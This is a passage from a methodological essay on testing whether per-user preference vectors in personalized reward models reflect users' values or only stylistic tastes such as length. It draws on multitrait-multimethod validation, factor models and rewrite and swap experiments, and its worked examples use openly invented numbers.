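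Baumgartner and Steenkamp's results give some idea of how strongly a style must correlate with questionnaire scores to matter. Controlling for answering styles lowered their correlations from 0.40 to 0.20 and from 0.28 to 0.02. By the formula, a single style that correlated equally with both questionnaires would need a correlation of about 0.5 with each to produce either drop. They controlled for several styles together, so this is only a rough equivalent.

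### Removing the value along with the style

Partial correlation treats a taste for verbosity as a confounder, something that affects both the vector and the survey and makes them look related. But that taste might be a consequence of the value being measured. People attached to tradition may like long, formal replies because they associate them with seriousness and respect. Controlling for the taste would then remove part of what the researchers were looking for, much as McCrae and Costa's correction for social desirability moved self-ratings further from spouses' ratings.

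The three correlations are the same in either case. In the example with 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50, the standardized regression weight of the vector on the survey, with verbosity held constant, is 0.10/0.75 = 0.13. If the value had caused the taste, the other 0.27 would be the part of its influence that passed through verbosity, and controlling for verbosity would discard that two-thirds of the relationship between the vector and the value. Whether researchers should discard it depends on whether they count such a taste as part of the value, and they can't determine that statistically.

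Dubois and colleagues faced a similar choice when they adjusted AlpacaEval for length. They describe length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of chatbot affects length and length affects the judge's preference. They wanted to estimate only the part of the chatbot's effect that does not pass through length. But a longer answer may contain more useful information, and their regression cannot separate that from padding.

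*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) provides a rare check on the size of such errors. It had GPT-4 answer AlpacaEval's questions in several ways and compared the benchmark's results with human judgments. It also introduced AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

| GPT-4's answers | Human win rate, usual references | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, references of similar length |
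|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Prompted for quality | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The last column is closer than the first to what Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate, because human judgments in the first column include the effect of length that the length-controlled rate is supposed to remove. Compared with the first column, the length-controlled rate is too high by 24 points for concise answers and too low by 17 for those prompted for quality. Compared with the last column, the errors are about 6, 2 and 10 points. The largest error still matters, because people preferred the answers prompted for quality even when the reference was about as long, and the statistical control erased that advantage completely.

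### Unmeasured and badly measured style

The opposite error is to remove too little style and mistake what remains for a value. Arena's first style controls covered length and formatting. Arena later added controls for emoji count and for tone, which a language model classified, and the ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The earlier controls had therefore left considerable style effects in the scores. Similarly, a user vector that still seems to capture values after researchers control for length might be capturing a taste for warmth or confidence.

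It can also be hard to tell whether tone is part of a reply's style or its substance. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the very negative replies win because some users ask a chatbot to insult them as a joke. A harsh reply is what these users asked for, so controlling for tone would discount some of its quality.

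Controlling for a measured feature can also fail if its effect is not linear. Suppose a user likes replies of about 150 words. She picks 150 words over 50 and 150 over 400, so her slope on length could be close to zero. Her length preference would then remain in Δ_⊥ if the embedding represents length in enough detail. Including the distance from a preferred length in s would help in this case. More generally, researchers can test whether a flexible model can predict length, tone or confidence from Δ_⊥. If it can, Δ_⊥ still contains style. Measuring style with concept vectors would add another source of error, since the vectors change with the model that generates their text.

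Random error in the style scores can make a vector appear to contain information about values when it has none. Suppose the vector and the value survey have nothing in common except verbosity, so that their correlation is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and controlling for perfectly measured verbosity would reduce it to zero. If the measure of verbosity has a reliability of only 0.5, its observed correlations with the vector and the survey shrink to 0.42 and 0.35. The partial correlation is then (0.30 − 0.15)/√(0.82 × 0.875) = 0.18, which is higher than the 0.14 in the earlier example.

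A user's weight on length could reach a reliability of 0.83 after 20 pairs that differ in length by one point, but that reliability would still leave a false correlation of 0.07. Recruiting more users would narrow the confidence interval around this false correlation without reducing it. Collecting more choices from each user would help, and so would a second measure of the same taste, which would let researchers estimate the reliability and correct for measurement error.

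Researchers should also estimate the style score from different choices than the ones they use to fit the vector. If they use the same choices for both, and a user happens to pick several long replies by chance, those picks will shift both her vector and her measured taste for verbosity. This inflates the correlation between the two, so controlling for style may remove too much.

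## Comparing several traits across several methods

Partialling out requires a good measure of every style that someone might mistake for a value, and researchers may not know in advance which styles those are. They can instead measure several preferences, each in several ways, and examine all the correlations together. Suppose a user vector's score for tradition correlates at 0.3 with a survey of traditional values. This is stronger evidence that the score reflects values if the survey is unrelated to the vector's score for length, and weaker evidence if a question about length predicts the tradition score just as well.

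### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Two psychologists set out this approach. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, describe every test as a "trait-method unit". A questionnaire score for honesty depends partly on how honest someone is and partly on how they fill in questionnaires, and nobody can separate the two influences with one trait and one method. Campbell and Fiske therefore ask researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to put every correlation into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. It has four kinds of entry:

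| Trait | Method | Name of the region | Possible reasons for a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Reliability diagonal | The measure gives consistent results |
| Same | Different | Validity diagonal | The methods agree about the trait |
| Different | Same | Heterotrait-monomethod triangle | The traits are related, or the method affects both scores |
| Different | Different | Heterotrait-heteromethod triangle | The traits are related, or the methods overlap |

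Each method has its own reliability diagonal, and each pair of methods has a validity diagonal. Reliability here is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ways, so the two differ only in degree.

Campbell and Fiske then give four criteria:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate significantly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
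2. These correlations should be higher than those between either measure and a different trait measured by the other method.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, which means that different methods of measuring the same trait give similar results. The other three criteria concern discriminant validity, which means that a measure distinguishes that trait from other traits.

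One of their examples shows why a single correlation can mislead. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes towards one's father and one's boss correlated at 0.64, which suggests a general attitude to authority. The researchers also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. Interview and checklist scores correlated moderately for fathers (0.40) but not for bosses (−0.10), and interview scores for fathers correlated at only 0.19 with checklist scores for bosses. Campbell and Fiske found no evidence of a general attitude. A user vector whose scores for religion and obedience rise together could mislead in the same way.

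In most of the matrices Campbell and Fiske collected, the method influenced the scores more than the trait did. One of the better matrices came from 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. For five representative traits, the correlations between self-ratings and teammates' ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 and averaged 0.30. Campbell and Fiske thought this result typical of the best personality ratings of their time, so demanding a correlation of 0.8 from a user vector would be unreasonable.

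### Factor models and why they fail

The criteria involve many separate comparisons and don't say how much of a score comes from the trait. Later researchers tried to estimate this with factor models. The most general of them, the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, describes a person's score on trait t by method m as

x_tm = λ_tm T_t + γ_tm M_m + ε_tm,

where T_t is the person's level of the trait, M_m is the effect the method has on that person's scores, and ε_tm is error. The loadings λ_tm and γ_tm give the strength of each influence. Traits may correlate with other traits and methods with other methods, but *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* notes the usual assumption that traits and methods are uncorrelated with each other.

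The model often has no unique solution, as a simple case shows. Suppose all scores are standardized, every trait has the same influence on its measures, and every method does too. Let a = λ² be the share of a score's variance that comes from the trait and b = γ² the share from the method. If φ_T is the correlation between any two traits and φ_M the correlation between any two methods, the matrix contains only three different values:

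- same trait, different methods: a + bφ_M
- different traits, same method: aφ_T + b
- different traits, different methods: aφ_T + bφ_M

There are four unknowns and three equations. Suppose the observed correlations are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. In one solution, the traits are unrelated and account for 30% of the variance, while the methods correlate at 0.5 and account for 40%. In another, the traits correlate at 0.4 and account for 50%, while the methods are unrelated and account for 20%. Both solutions reproduce the matrix exactly, so we could not tell which is correct with any amount of data.

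Real loadings are rarely all equal, but they can be close enough to cause estimation problems. Brannick and Spector (1990), in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted the general model to 18 published matrices. The estimation failed to converge on an answer for 12 of them, and it gave impossible values, such as negative variances or correlations above 1, for 17. Small samples don't seem to explain this, since only one of the eight matrices based on more than 200 people gave a usable solution. In simulations, a trivial error in specifying one parameter could prevent convergence.

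The correlated-uniqueness model is a more stable alternative. It lets the errors of measures that share a method correlate, instead of using method factors. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, compared it with the general model on 255 matrices of real data and 180 of simulated data. The correlated-uniqueness model gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones, while the general model did so for only 24% and 22%. The general model did better when both the matrix and the sample were large.

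The correlated-uniqueness model gains this stability by assuming that different methods have unrelated effects. In the example above, it would always give the solution in which the trait accounts for 50% of the variance, even if the true figure were 30%. Two user vectors fitted to the same person's pairwise choices almost certainly share some method effects, which the model would include in its estimate of the trait.

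Eid proposed a model with one method factor fewer than there are methods. The researcher picks one method as the standard, and each trait then means what that method measures. The method factors describe how the other methods depart from it. If a values survey were the standard, the model would estimate how much of a vector's tradition score the survey can predict and how much is specific to the vector. These estimates depend on the choice of standard, but the researcher makes that choice openly.

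*Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* distinguishes interchangeable methods from structurally different ones and finds that researchers have often fitted models meant for interchangeable methods to data from structurally different ones. Two vectors learned from different generators' replies are nearly interchangeable, like two raters from the same group, but a vector and a survey are different kinds of evidence. A model that treated all of them alike would fit this design poorly.

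Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that experts still disagree about which factor model to use. They propose returning to Campbell and Fiske's comparisons with better statistics. They would estimate each combination of trait and method from several indicators, which corrects the correlations for measurement error, and then test each criterion formally. For a user vector, the indicators would have to come from separate batches of the user's choices. Scoring one fitted vector on several sets of replies would not be enough, because every score would share the same estimation error.

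### A matrix for user vectors

A matrix for this question needs at least two values and two style preferences. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions are reasonable choices for the values because researchers have already used them to score chatbot replies. The style preferences could be for longer replies and for lists over prose. Movva and colleagues found that annotators differed most on the preference for lists over prose. Campbell and Fiske advise including some traits that should be unrelated, and there is little reason to expect people who like lists to be more or less religious.

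Preferences about length and lists count as traits here, though a researcher interested only in values would call them contamination. Campbell and Fiske note that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure.

Each of the four traits needs a score from each of four methods:

| Method | What the user provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | Choices between replies from one generator | Any link between values and style in that generator's writing |
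| Vector 2 | Choices on other prompts, between replies from a different generator | Shares the pairwise task with vector 1 |
| Survey | Answers about values and about how replies should be written | Answering styles, and limited self-knowledge |
| Written instructions | A description of how an AI system should answer them | People may not mention some of the traits |

The second generator matters because the first may make traditional replies longer, so a user who likes long replies would appear traditional. If the second generator doesn't do this, or makes traditional replies shorter, the false score for tradition should not carry over to vector 2. Using a different embedding model for vector 2 would make the two methods even more independent.

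The survey has to cover both style and values, or half of its entries in the matrix would be missing. The instructions also have to cover both. In PRISM-X, people's instructions differed mainly in things like brevity, neutrality and warmth, so researchers would need to ask directly how the system should handle questions about religion, family or national pride. Raters who know nothing else about the user could then score the instructions on all four traits.

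With 16 scores, the full matrix has 120 correlations besides the reliabilities. Of these, 24 compare the same trait across methods, 24 compare different traits within a method, and 72 compare different traits across methods.

### Scoring users on the same replies

Correlating the vectors' coordinates would be meaningless because what each coordinate means depends on the basis. Vectors 1 and 2 come from separate training runs with different bases, so the third coordinate of one has no particular connection to the third coordinate of the other.

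The solution is to have each vector score the same texts. For each trait, researchers prepare n pairs of replies that differ in that trait and are otherwise as similar as possible. If Δ_i is the difference between the embeddings in pair i, taken as the more traditional reply minus the less traditional one, then user u's score for tradition is

s_u = (1/n) Σ_i Δ_iᵀ V w_u.

This is how much higher the user's reward function scores the traditional replies, on average. It depends only on the product V w_u, so it is the same in every basis. Two systems with different embedding models can also score the same texts, even though their vectors can't be compared directly. The pairs should come from several models other than the two generators, because concept vectors change a lot with the model that writes the text.

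Correlating scores across users also prevents a vector from passing the test by storing tastes that everybody shares. The population direction adds the same amount to everyone's score for tradition, and adding a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

People who choose more consistently have larger vectors, which complicates comparisons between traits. Suppose two users like long replies and lists to the same degree, but one chooses more consistently and has a vector twice as large. That user's scores for length and lists are then both double the other's. Across many users, such differences in consistency could make the two scores correlate even if the tastes were unrelated. Researchers can reduce the problem by dividing each person's scores by the standard deviation of the reward differences their vector produces across a broad set of ordinary reply pairs.

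### A worked example

The following matrix uses two of the traits and three of the methods, with invented numbers for 200 users. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and correlations between measures of the same trait are in bold.

| | Vector 1, tradition | Vector 1, length | Vector 2, tradition | Vector 2, length | Survey, tradition | Survey, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector 1, tradition | (0.60) | | | | | |
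| Vector 1, length | 0.50 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Vector 2, tradition | **0.14** | 0.28 | (0.60) | | | |
| Vector 2, length | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Survey, tradition | **0.05** | 0.04 | **0.04** | 0.03 | (0.85) | |
| Survey, length | 0.22 | **0.45** | 0.20 | **0.42** | 0.10 | (0.75) |

The three measures of preference for length agree, with pairwise correlations of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.42. For tradition, the two vectors correlate at 0.14, which is only just distinguishable from zero with 200 users, and neither is clearly related to the survey.

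The tradition scores look worse when compared across traits. Vector 1's tradition score correlates more strongly with vector 2's length score (0.30) than with vector 2's tradition score (0.14), and more strongly with survey answers about length (0.22) than with those about tradition (0.05). Length doesn't have this problem, because each of its bold correlations is well above the correlations between different traits measured by different methods.

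The results for length are mixed when compared with the agreement between different traits within one method. The agreement on length between the vectors (0.60) is higher than the agreement between tradition and length within each vector (0.50 and 0.45). But the agreement on length between vector 1 and the survey (0.45) is slightly lower than the higher of those two figures. Campbell and Fiske found that measures of individual differences usually fail this comparison, so a failure here would not be a strong reason to doubt that the vectors capture a taste for length.

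It is hard to judge from only two traits whether traits relate to one another in the same way across methods, which is one reason to include four in the full design. Even so, tradition and length are correlated in both vectors but hardly at all in the survey. People who call themselves traditional don't report wanting longer answers, so the link probably comes from the replies or the fitting procedure.

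The taste for length can account for all the agreement between the two tradition scores. The matrix fits a model in which that taste has loadings of 0.40 on vector 1's tradition score and 0.35 on vector 2's, which gives the full correlation between them (0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14). Unreliable measurement explains little of the weak correlation between vector 1's tradition score and the survey, since correcting for attenuation raises it only from 0.05 to 0.07.

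The tradition score from vector 1 was fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.60, but it partly reflected how much each user liked long replies and otherwise reflected something specific to one generator's replies. A researcher who had only vector 1 might have concluded that the score measured each user's attachment to tradition.

### Patterns for values, artifacts and noise

Other results would favour different answers. These invented figures show how the entries for tradition might look in each case:

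| Explanation | Reliability of the vector's score | Vector 1 with vector 2 | Vector with survey | Tradition with length in one vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vectors capture the value | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| The score is an artifact of pairwise choice | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| There is no individual signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |

If the vectors capture values, their tradition scores should agree with each other, with the survey and with the written instructions. These correlations should also be stronger than those between tradition and the other three traits. The length scores could agree equally well, because a vector can capture both a value and a preference for length.

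An artifact of pairwise choice would make the two vectors agree with each other but with no other measure. For example, some users might skim both replies and pick the one that looks more polished, whichever generator wrote them. Because that habit would affect all the scores, vector 1's tradition score should correlate about as strongly with vector 2's length score as with vector 2's tradition score. If the two tradition scores agreed only with each other, the vectors might capture a real preference about traditional content that people don't express elsewhere.

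In the last row, where there is no individual signal, vectors fitted to separate halves of a person's choices would give unrelated scores, and no vector score could correlate with the survey. But tradition and length scores from the same vector might still correlate strongly, because the same estimation error affects both. If the average embedding differences for the two traits have a cosine of 0.5, random noise spread evenly over all directions would give a correlation of about 0.5. Campbell and Fiske also warn that errors are correlated within a method and independent between methods. A strong correlation between scores from the same vector is therefore not evidence that the vector contains information about the person.

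The survey and the instructions would help explain a null result. If they correlated at 0.4 on tradition while both vectors had correlations near zero, the users would have measurable values that the vectors had missed. The next step would be to check whether the replies differed in those values at all. If the survey and the instructions also disagreed, the researchers might have defined or measured the trait badly.

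### How many users the matrix needs

A common approximation for the number of people needed to detect a correlation r is

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)² + 3,

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. For r = 0.2, artanh r is 0.203 and N is about 194. A correlation of 0.4 needs about 47 people and one of 0.1 about 780.

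An observed correlation of 0.2 is a realistic target. The reliabilities in the earlier example were 0.33 for a user's weight on tradition and 0.8 for the survey, so a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.21.

Two hundred users would still be too few for the whole matrix. Testing all 24 same-trait correlations at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average if every true correlation were zero. With a strict correction for 24 tests, detecting a correlation of r = 0.2 would require about 380 users.

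Comparing traits requires even more users. To tell a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.1, researchers would need about 1,500 users if the sampling errors of the two estimates were independent. They would need around 750 if both correlations involved the same survey score and the two vector scores correlated at 0.5, because the errors would partly cancel. Averaging over several traits and pairs of methods, as Marsh and colleagues do, would also reduce the number needed.

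The 530 people who returned for PRISM-X would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.12 if their preference vectors were reliable. The vectors probably would not be, because PRISM has few choices per person. Community Alignment would be more suitable, though researchers would have to give its annotators the survey and collect instructions from them.

### Existing uses with language models

Several studies have applied this reasoning to language models. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to estimate psychological profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people. Each profile had 26 scales, including Schwartz's ten values. One method matched words in the post against dictionaries of emotional and social terms, and the other had GPT-4o identify psychological patterns in the post. GPT-4o then used each method's findings separately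 to answer questionnaires as if it had written the post.

The two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06 (range 0.01 to 0.12). With 5,001 posts, 0.06 is probably distinguishable from zero, but it is too weak to be worth pursuing. Correlations between different traits were similarly low. Yet when Harry and colleagues compared the two 26-number profiles of each post, the average correlation was 0.71. They conclude that the methods capture the same traits with different calibrations.

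That explanation is doubtful, because differences in calibration don't affect correlations. If one method gave every post two extra points on neuroticism, or used twice the range, its correlation with the other method would not change. A simpler explanation is that both methods gave most people a similar profile, say with high benevolence and a low appetite for gambling. The published formula appears to use the scores before normalization, and the scales have different ranges, which would increase the resemblance. Correlating one person's profile from the first method with a different person's from the second would test this. If the result were also close to 0.7, the agreement would contain almost no information about individuals. Comparing whole user vectors by their cosine could mislead in the same way, since most of each vector may be a direction shared across the population.

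*EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used five language-model judging protocols to determine whether conversations about depression contained enough information to assess each of nine symptoms. Judgments of the same symptom by different protocols correlated at 0.738 on average, and judgments of different symptoms by the same protocol at 0.309. After the researchers subtracted each participant's mean, these correlations were 0.620 and −0.069.

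The change suggests that much of the 0.309 came from differences between conversations, with some people revealing more about every symptom. Centring pushes such correlations below zero, as it does with Schwartz's value scores, so the small negative value doesn't mean that the symptoms oppose each other. Subtracting each user's mean from their vector scores would also push correlations below zero, and the effect would be larger with only four traits.

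All five methods were language models reading the same text, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity. Xu and colleagues say that the correlations of 0.738 and 0.309 don't independently confirm validity. A later panel of three models also agreed more about the same symptom (0.514) than about different ones (0.235). But when the researchers edited conversations to add or remove evidence, individual model judges reached the intended verdict only 4–28% of the time, compared with 80–92% for people. Two user vectors could likewise agree just because they share an embedding model and a choice task.

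The closest parallel to the worked example is Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, in which the respondents were language models. Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical chatbot behaviour, gave each item to 25 models 30 times, and found five highly reliable traits. He then had 151 people rate samples of the same models' replies.

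| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Self-report with model judges | Human ratings with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged 0.09, and only verbosity, the most obviously stylistic trait, showed much agreement. Even that agreement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The guardedness result is more informative, because people and model judges agreed about which models were cautious, while the models' own descriptions were unrelated to either group's ratings.

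For responsiveness, self-reports agreed far more with model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18), and controlling for length and formatting did not remove the difference. With 25 models, this may be chance. Still, if one language model scored users' written instructions for a matrix and another wrote the fixed reply pairs, the two methods might agree because language models share assumptions, so people should score at least some of the instructions.

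In the earlier *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) compared methods that were much more alike. They gave 18 models two questionnaires about the same five personality traits, and required correlations between matching traits to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. A model that passes this test answers the two questionnaires consistently, but Contreras's results suggest that passing may reveal little about how the model behaves.

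These studies compared scores for posts, conversations or models, and none of them tested user vectors. We therefore can't use their numbers to predict how a matrix for users would turn out.

### When surveys and choices disagree

A defender of the values account could object that a user's survey answers and choices needn't agree. Someone may care about religious tradition in her own life and still want secular answers from a chatbot, perhaps because she doesn't think a machine should talk about faith. Her survey would show a strong attachment to tradition and her vector would not, though both would be accurate.

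When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering that neither measures the trait, that only one does, or that the trait is not a single thing and takes a different form in each setting. They also don't require a measure to match the trait it is named after. In one of their examples, a test in which people invented dialogue for pictures of groups was meant to show how often they gave opinions, but it predicted how often they disagreed with others. Campbell and Fiske say such a correlation could count as evidence of validity if a theory had predicted it.

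Researchers can address the objection within the matrix by stating beforehand where the value should matter. The woman in the example might want traditional advice about planning a christening but a neutral answer about the history of baptism. Her survey score should then predict her vector's scores on the first kind of reply but not the second. Averaging both kinds into one tradition score could hide a real relationship.

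The user's written instructions would also help because, like her choices, they concern what she wants from an AI system. If the vectors matched the instructions but not the survey, they would seem to capture a real preference about how chatbots should behave. That would be useful for personalization, but a preference only about chatbots is not a value as defined here, and a company would be wrong to treat the vector as a record of her religious views.

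The objection is harder to accept if the vector's tradition score does not agree with the survey, the instructions or a second vector. One could still say that the user's choices reveal a value she expresses nowhere else, but then no result could count against the claim. Anyone who defends the claim should at least be able to name another behaviour that the score predicts better than her preference for length does.

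## Tests that rewrite replies or change the user vector

A correlation between a user vector's tradition score and a survey of values can always have an unmeasured cause. An experiment avoids this problem by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. Researchers can rewrite a reply in a new style with the same stance, or reverse the stance and keep the style. If the user's reward function then gives the reply a different score, the feature they changed caused the difference.

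Simple comparisons of existing texts can mislead. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The typos lowered a reward model's scores, so the model appeared to penalize opening vowels. Preferences for length and for tradition can be confused in a user vector in the same way.

When GPT-4o rewrote each review to begin with a consonant, it also corrected typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite didn't isolate the effect of the first letter. One review scored −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 after. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again. It also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly showed no effect of the first letter. On several leading reward models, this method gave a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison did.

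The correction works if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the attribute under study. Typo corrections meet both conditions, but changes to an argument may not.

### Scoring four versions of one reply

The simplest test needs only a learned user vector and some careful rewriting. Researchers take a question on which the value is at stake, such as whether shops should close on Sundays. They prepare a reply in favour and a reply against, each in a long, formal version and a short, chatty one. *EVALUESTEER* crossed values and styles like this for users with written profiles. Here the user's learned reward function scores all four versions, as in this invented example:

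| Stance | Long and formal | Short and chatty |
|---|---|---|
| For Sunday closing | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Against Sunday closing | 2.0 | 0.6 |

The main effect of stance is the average advantage of the traditional reply when style is equal, or [(2.6 − 2.0) + (0.8 − 0.6)]/2 = 0.4. The main effect of style is the average advantage of the long reply when stance is equal, or [(2.6 − 0.8) + (2.0 − 0.6)]/2 = 1.6, which is four times as large. This user would choose the short traditional reply over the long secular one with a probability of 0.23.

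But these scores include tastes that everyone shares. Suppose the population direction gives the two traditional replies 1.7 and 0.3, and the two secular ones 1.9 and 0.3. Its stance effect is −0.1 and its style effect is 1.5. Subtracting these from the user's effects leaves 0.5 for stance and 0.1 for style. She likes long replies about as much as everyone else does, and differs mostly in her attachment to tradition. Researchers who compared only the raw effects would have concluded that she differs mostly in her taste for long replies.

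The ratio of the two effects also depends on how much the versions differ. *EVALUESTEER*, for example, uses strong contrasts in style. Researchers could divide each effect by the typical difference between replies in ordinary data. They could also avoid the ratio and check whether the stance effect is reliable by fitting vectors to separate halves of each user's choices.

One question is not enough, since someone who works in a shop may favour Sunday closing for reasons unrelated to tradition. If a user's stance effect varied across questions with a standard deviation of 0.6, averaging over 30 questions on topics such as weddings, schooling and food would give a standard error of 0.11. An effect of 0.5 would then be easy to distinguish from zero.

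### Reversing the style cues on a new topic

Researchers can use a user's choices to test whether a vector has learned a value or the style that usually goes with it. They fit the vector to choices about one topic, such as weddings, where the traditional replies are mostly long and formal. They then test it on another topic that involves the same value, such as school uniforms. The traditional reply is the long, formal one in half of the new pairs and the short, chatty one in the other half.

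Both halves are necessary because a change of topic alone could lower accuracy. Suppose the user keeps choosing the traditional reply, and the vector predicts 70% of her choices when the style cues are unchanged but only 35% when they are reversed. Accuracy below 50% means the vector is predicting the wrong reply because of its style. A vector that captured only her attachment to tradition would be equally accurate on both halves.

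The user has to make these choices herself. If she switches to the long secular replies when the cues are reversed, she probably wanted long replies all along, and a vector that predicts the switch has represented her correctly. A test that used her survey to label the traditional reply as correct would wrongly score that prediction as an error.

A failure is also hard to interpret if every wedding pair linked tradition with length, because it would show only how training resolved the ambiguity between them. Researchers could reverse the cues in one wedding pair out of five and refit the vector. If accuracy on the reversed uniform pairs rose sharply, the vector could represent the value, but the original choices had not separated it from length.

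In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on models' own preferences between tasks. They trained a linear probe on the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B to predict how strongly the model preferred each task. Its predictions correlated with the model's preferences at 0.867 on new tasks, and at 0.834 when the topic was missing from training. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, which had access only to the content of the tasks, did worse. These results suggest that preference probes can transfer between topics, but the test did not reverse any style cues. A study of user vectors would need a similar baseline that predicts choices from length, tone and formatting alone.

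### Exchanging one user's vector for another's

A third test compares the replies a personalized system writes for two users who disagree about tradition but have similar tastes in length and tone. Researchers generate replies to the same prompts with each user's vector, keeping the model and its settings fixed. One group of judges rates the stance of each reply and another rates its style, without knowing whose vector the system used. If the vectors capture values, swapping them should change the stance ratings and leave the style ratings mostly unchanged. For a second pair of users, who agree about tradition but differ in style, swapping the vectors should mainly change the style ratings if the vectors capture style.

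The choice of the other user matters, as Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, found. Their system compresses a user's past news articles into eight vectors, which help a frozen language model to categorize a new article. They kept the trained system fixed and replaced the user's history with others:

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
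| Other people's articles, matched on category and text | 78.4% |
| None, in a system trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

Most of the ten-point drop with a random user's history came from a change of subject, so the drop is weak evidence that the system had learned much about each individual. Lists of article categories, without any text, reproduced 86% of the drop. For users who were not in the training data, a person's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

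These vectors summarized articles rather than choices between replies, but swapping preference vectors between users could have the same problem. If one user had judged recipes and another political arguments, their vectors might produce different replies even if the two users had identical values. The replacement vector should therefore come from someone who judged similar prompts. The test should also include replies generated with the population direction alone, to show whether the user's own vector improves replies or the other user's vector only makes them worse.

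Two further conditions would help interpret the result. The first uses a random vector of the same size. When Gilg and colleagues added their preference vector to the model's activity for one task and subtracted it for the other, the probability of choosing the first task rose to about 99%, whereas a random direction had no effect. The second uses an artificial vector built to reward traditional replies, similar to the preferences that Eldagla and colleagues planted in their data. If judges can't detect a change in stance even with that vector, the test is too weak to detect one with real users' vectors.

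### Accurate scores and better replies

The factored reward can only score replies, so the exchange test needs a separate procedure that uses those scores to produce text, and this procedure can fail. One option is to generate many replies and keep the highest-scoring one. Another is reward-guided decoding, which adds the reward to the language model's own score for each possible next token.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better replies under reward-guided decoding. They measured how often the combined token scores favoured the reply a user had preferred. On Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between this measure and the reward model's accuracy was only 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. On PRISM, no personalized reward model predicted users'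 choices as well as a single shared model, which was right 77.9% of the time.

They then built a benchmark from researchers' abstracts and titles to compare generated titles with the ones the authors wrote. A shared reward model ranked the author's title above another researcher's in 85.0% of cases, while LoRe did so in 65.6%. But when each was used to guide a seven-billion-parameter model, the generated titles scored the same 46.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the real titles. The model scored 45.5 without guidance and 48.9 when its prompt included relevant examples.

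The shared reward model nevertheless rated the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time. An exchange test would be just as circular if it used the user's vector to judge replies produced with that vector, so it needs independent judges.

The gap may be smaller with other ways of generating replies. Reward-guided decoding has to score unfinished text, and a reward model trained on complete replies may do this badly. Titles also leave little room for personal taste. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalized ranking model chose among 64 finished texts. On all nine datasets, its choices were closer to the users' own writing than the choices of four general reward models, but its margins over the best of the four were small, at 0.010 to 0.048 on a similar measure that runs from 0 to 1.

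A null result in the exchange test could therefore mean that the vectors contain nothing about the users' values, or that the generator failed to use what they contain. Researchers can check for the second problem by scoring both sets of replies with both vectors. Unless each vector gives higher scores to the replies generated with it, the exchange has failed, and the judges' ratings can't show what the vectors contain.

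### Personalized RewardBench

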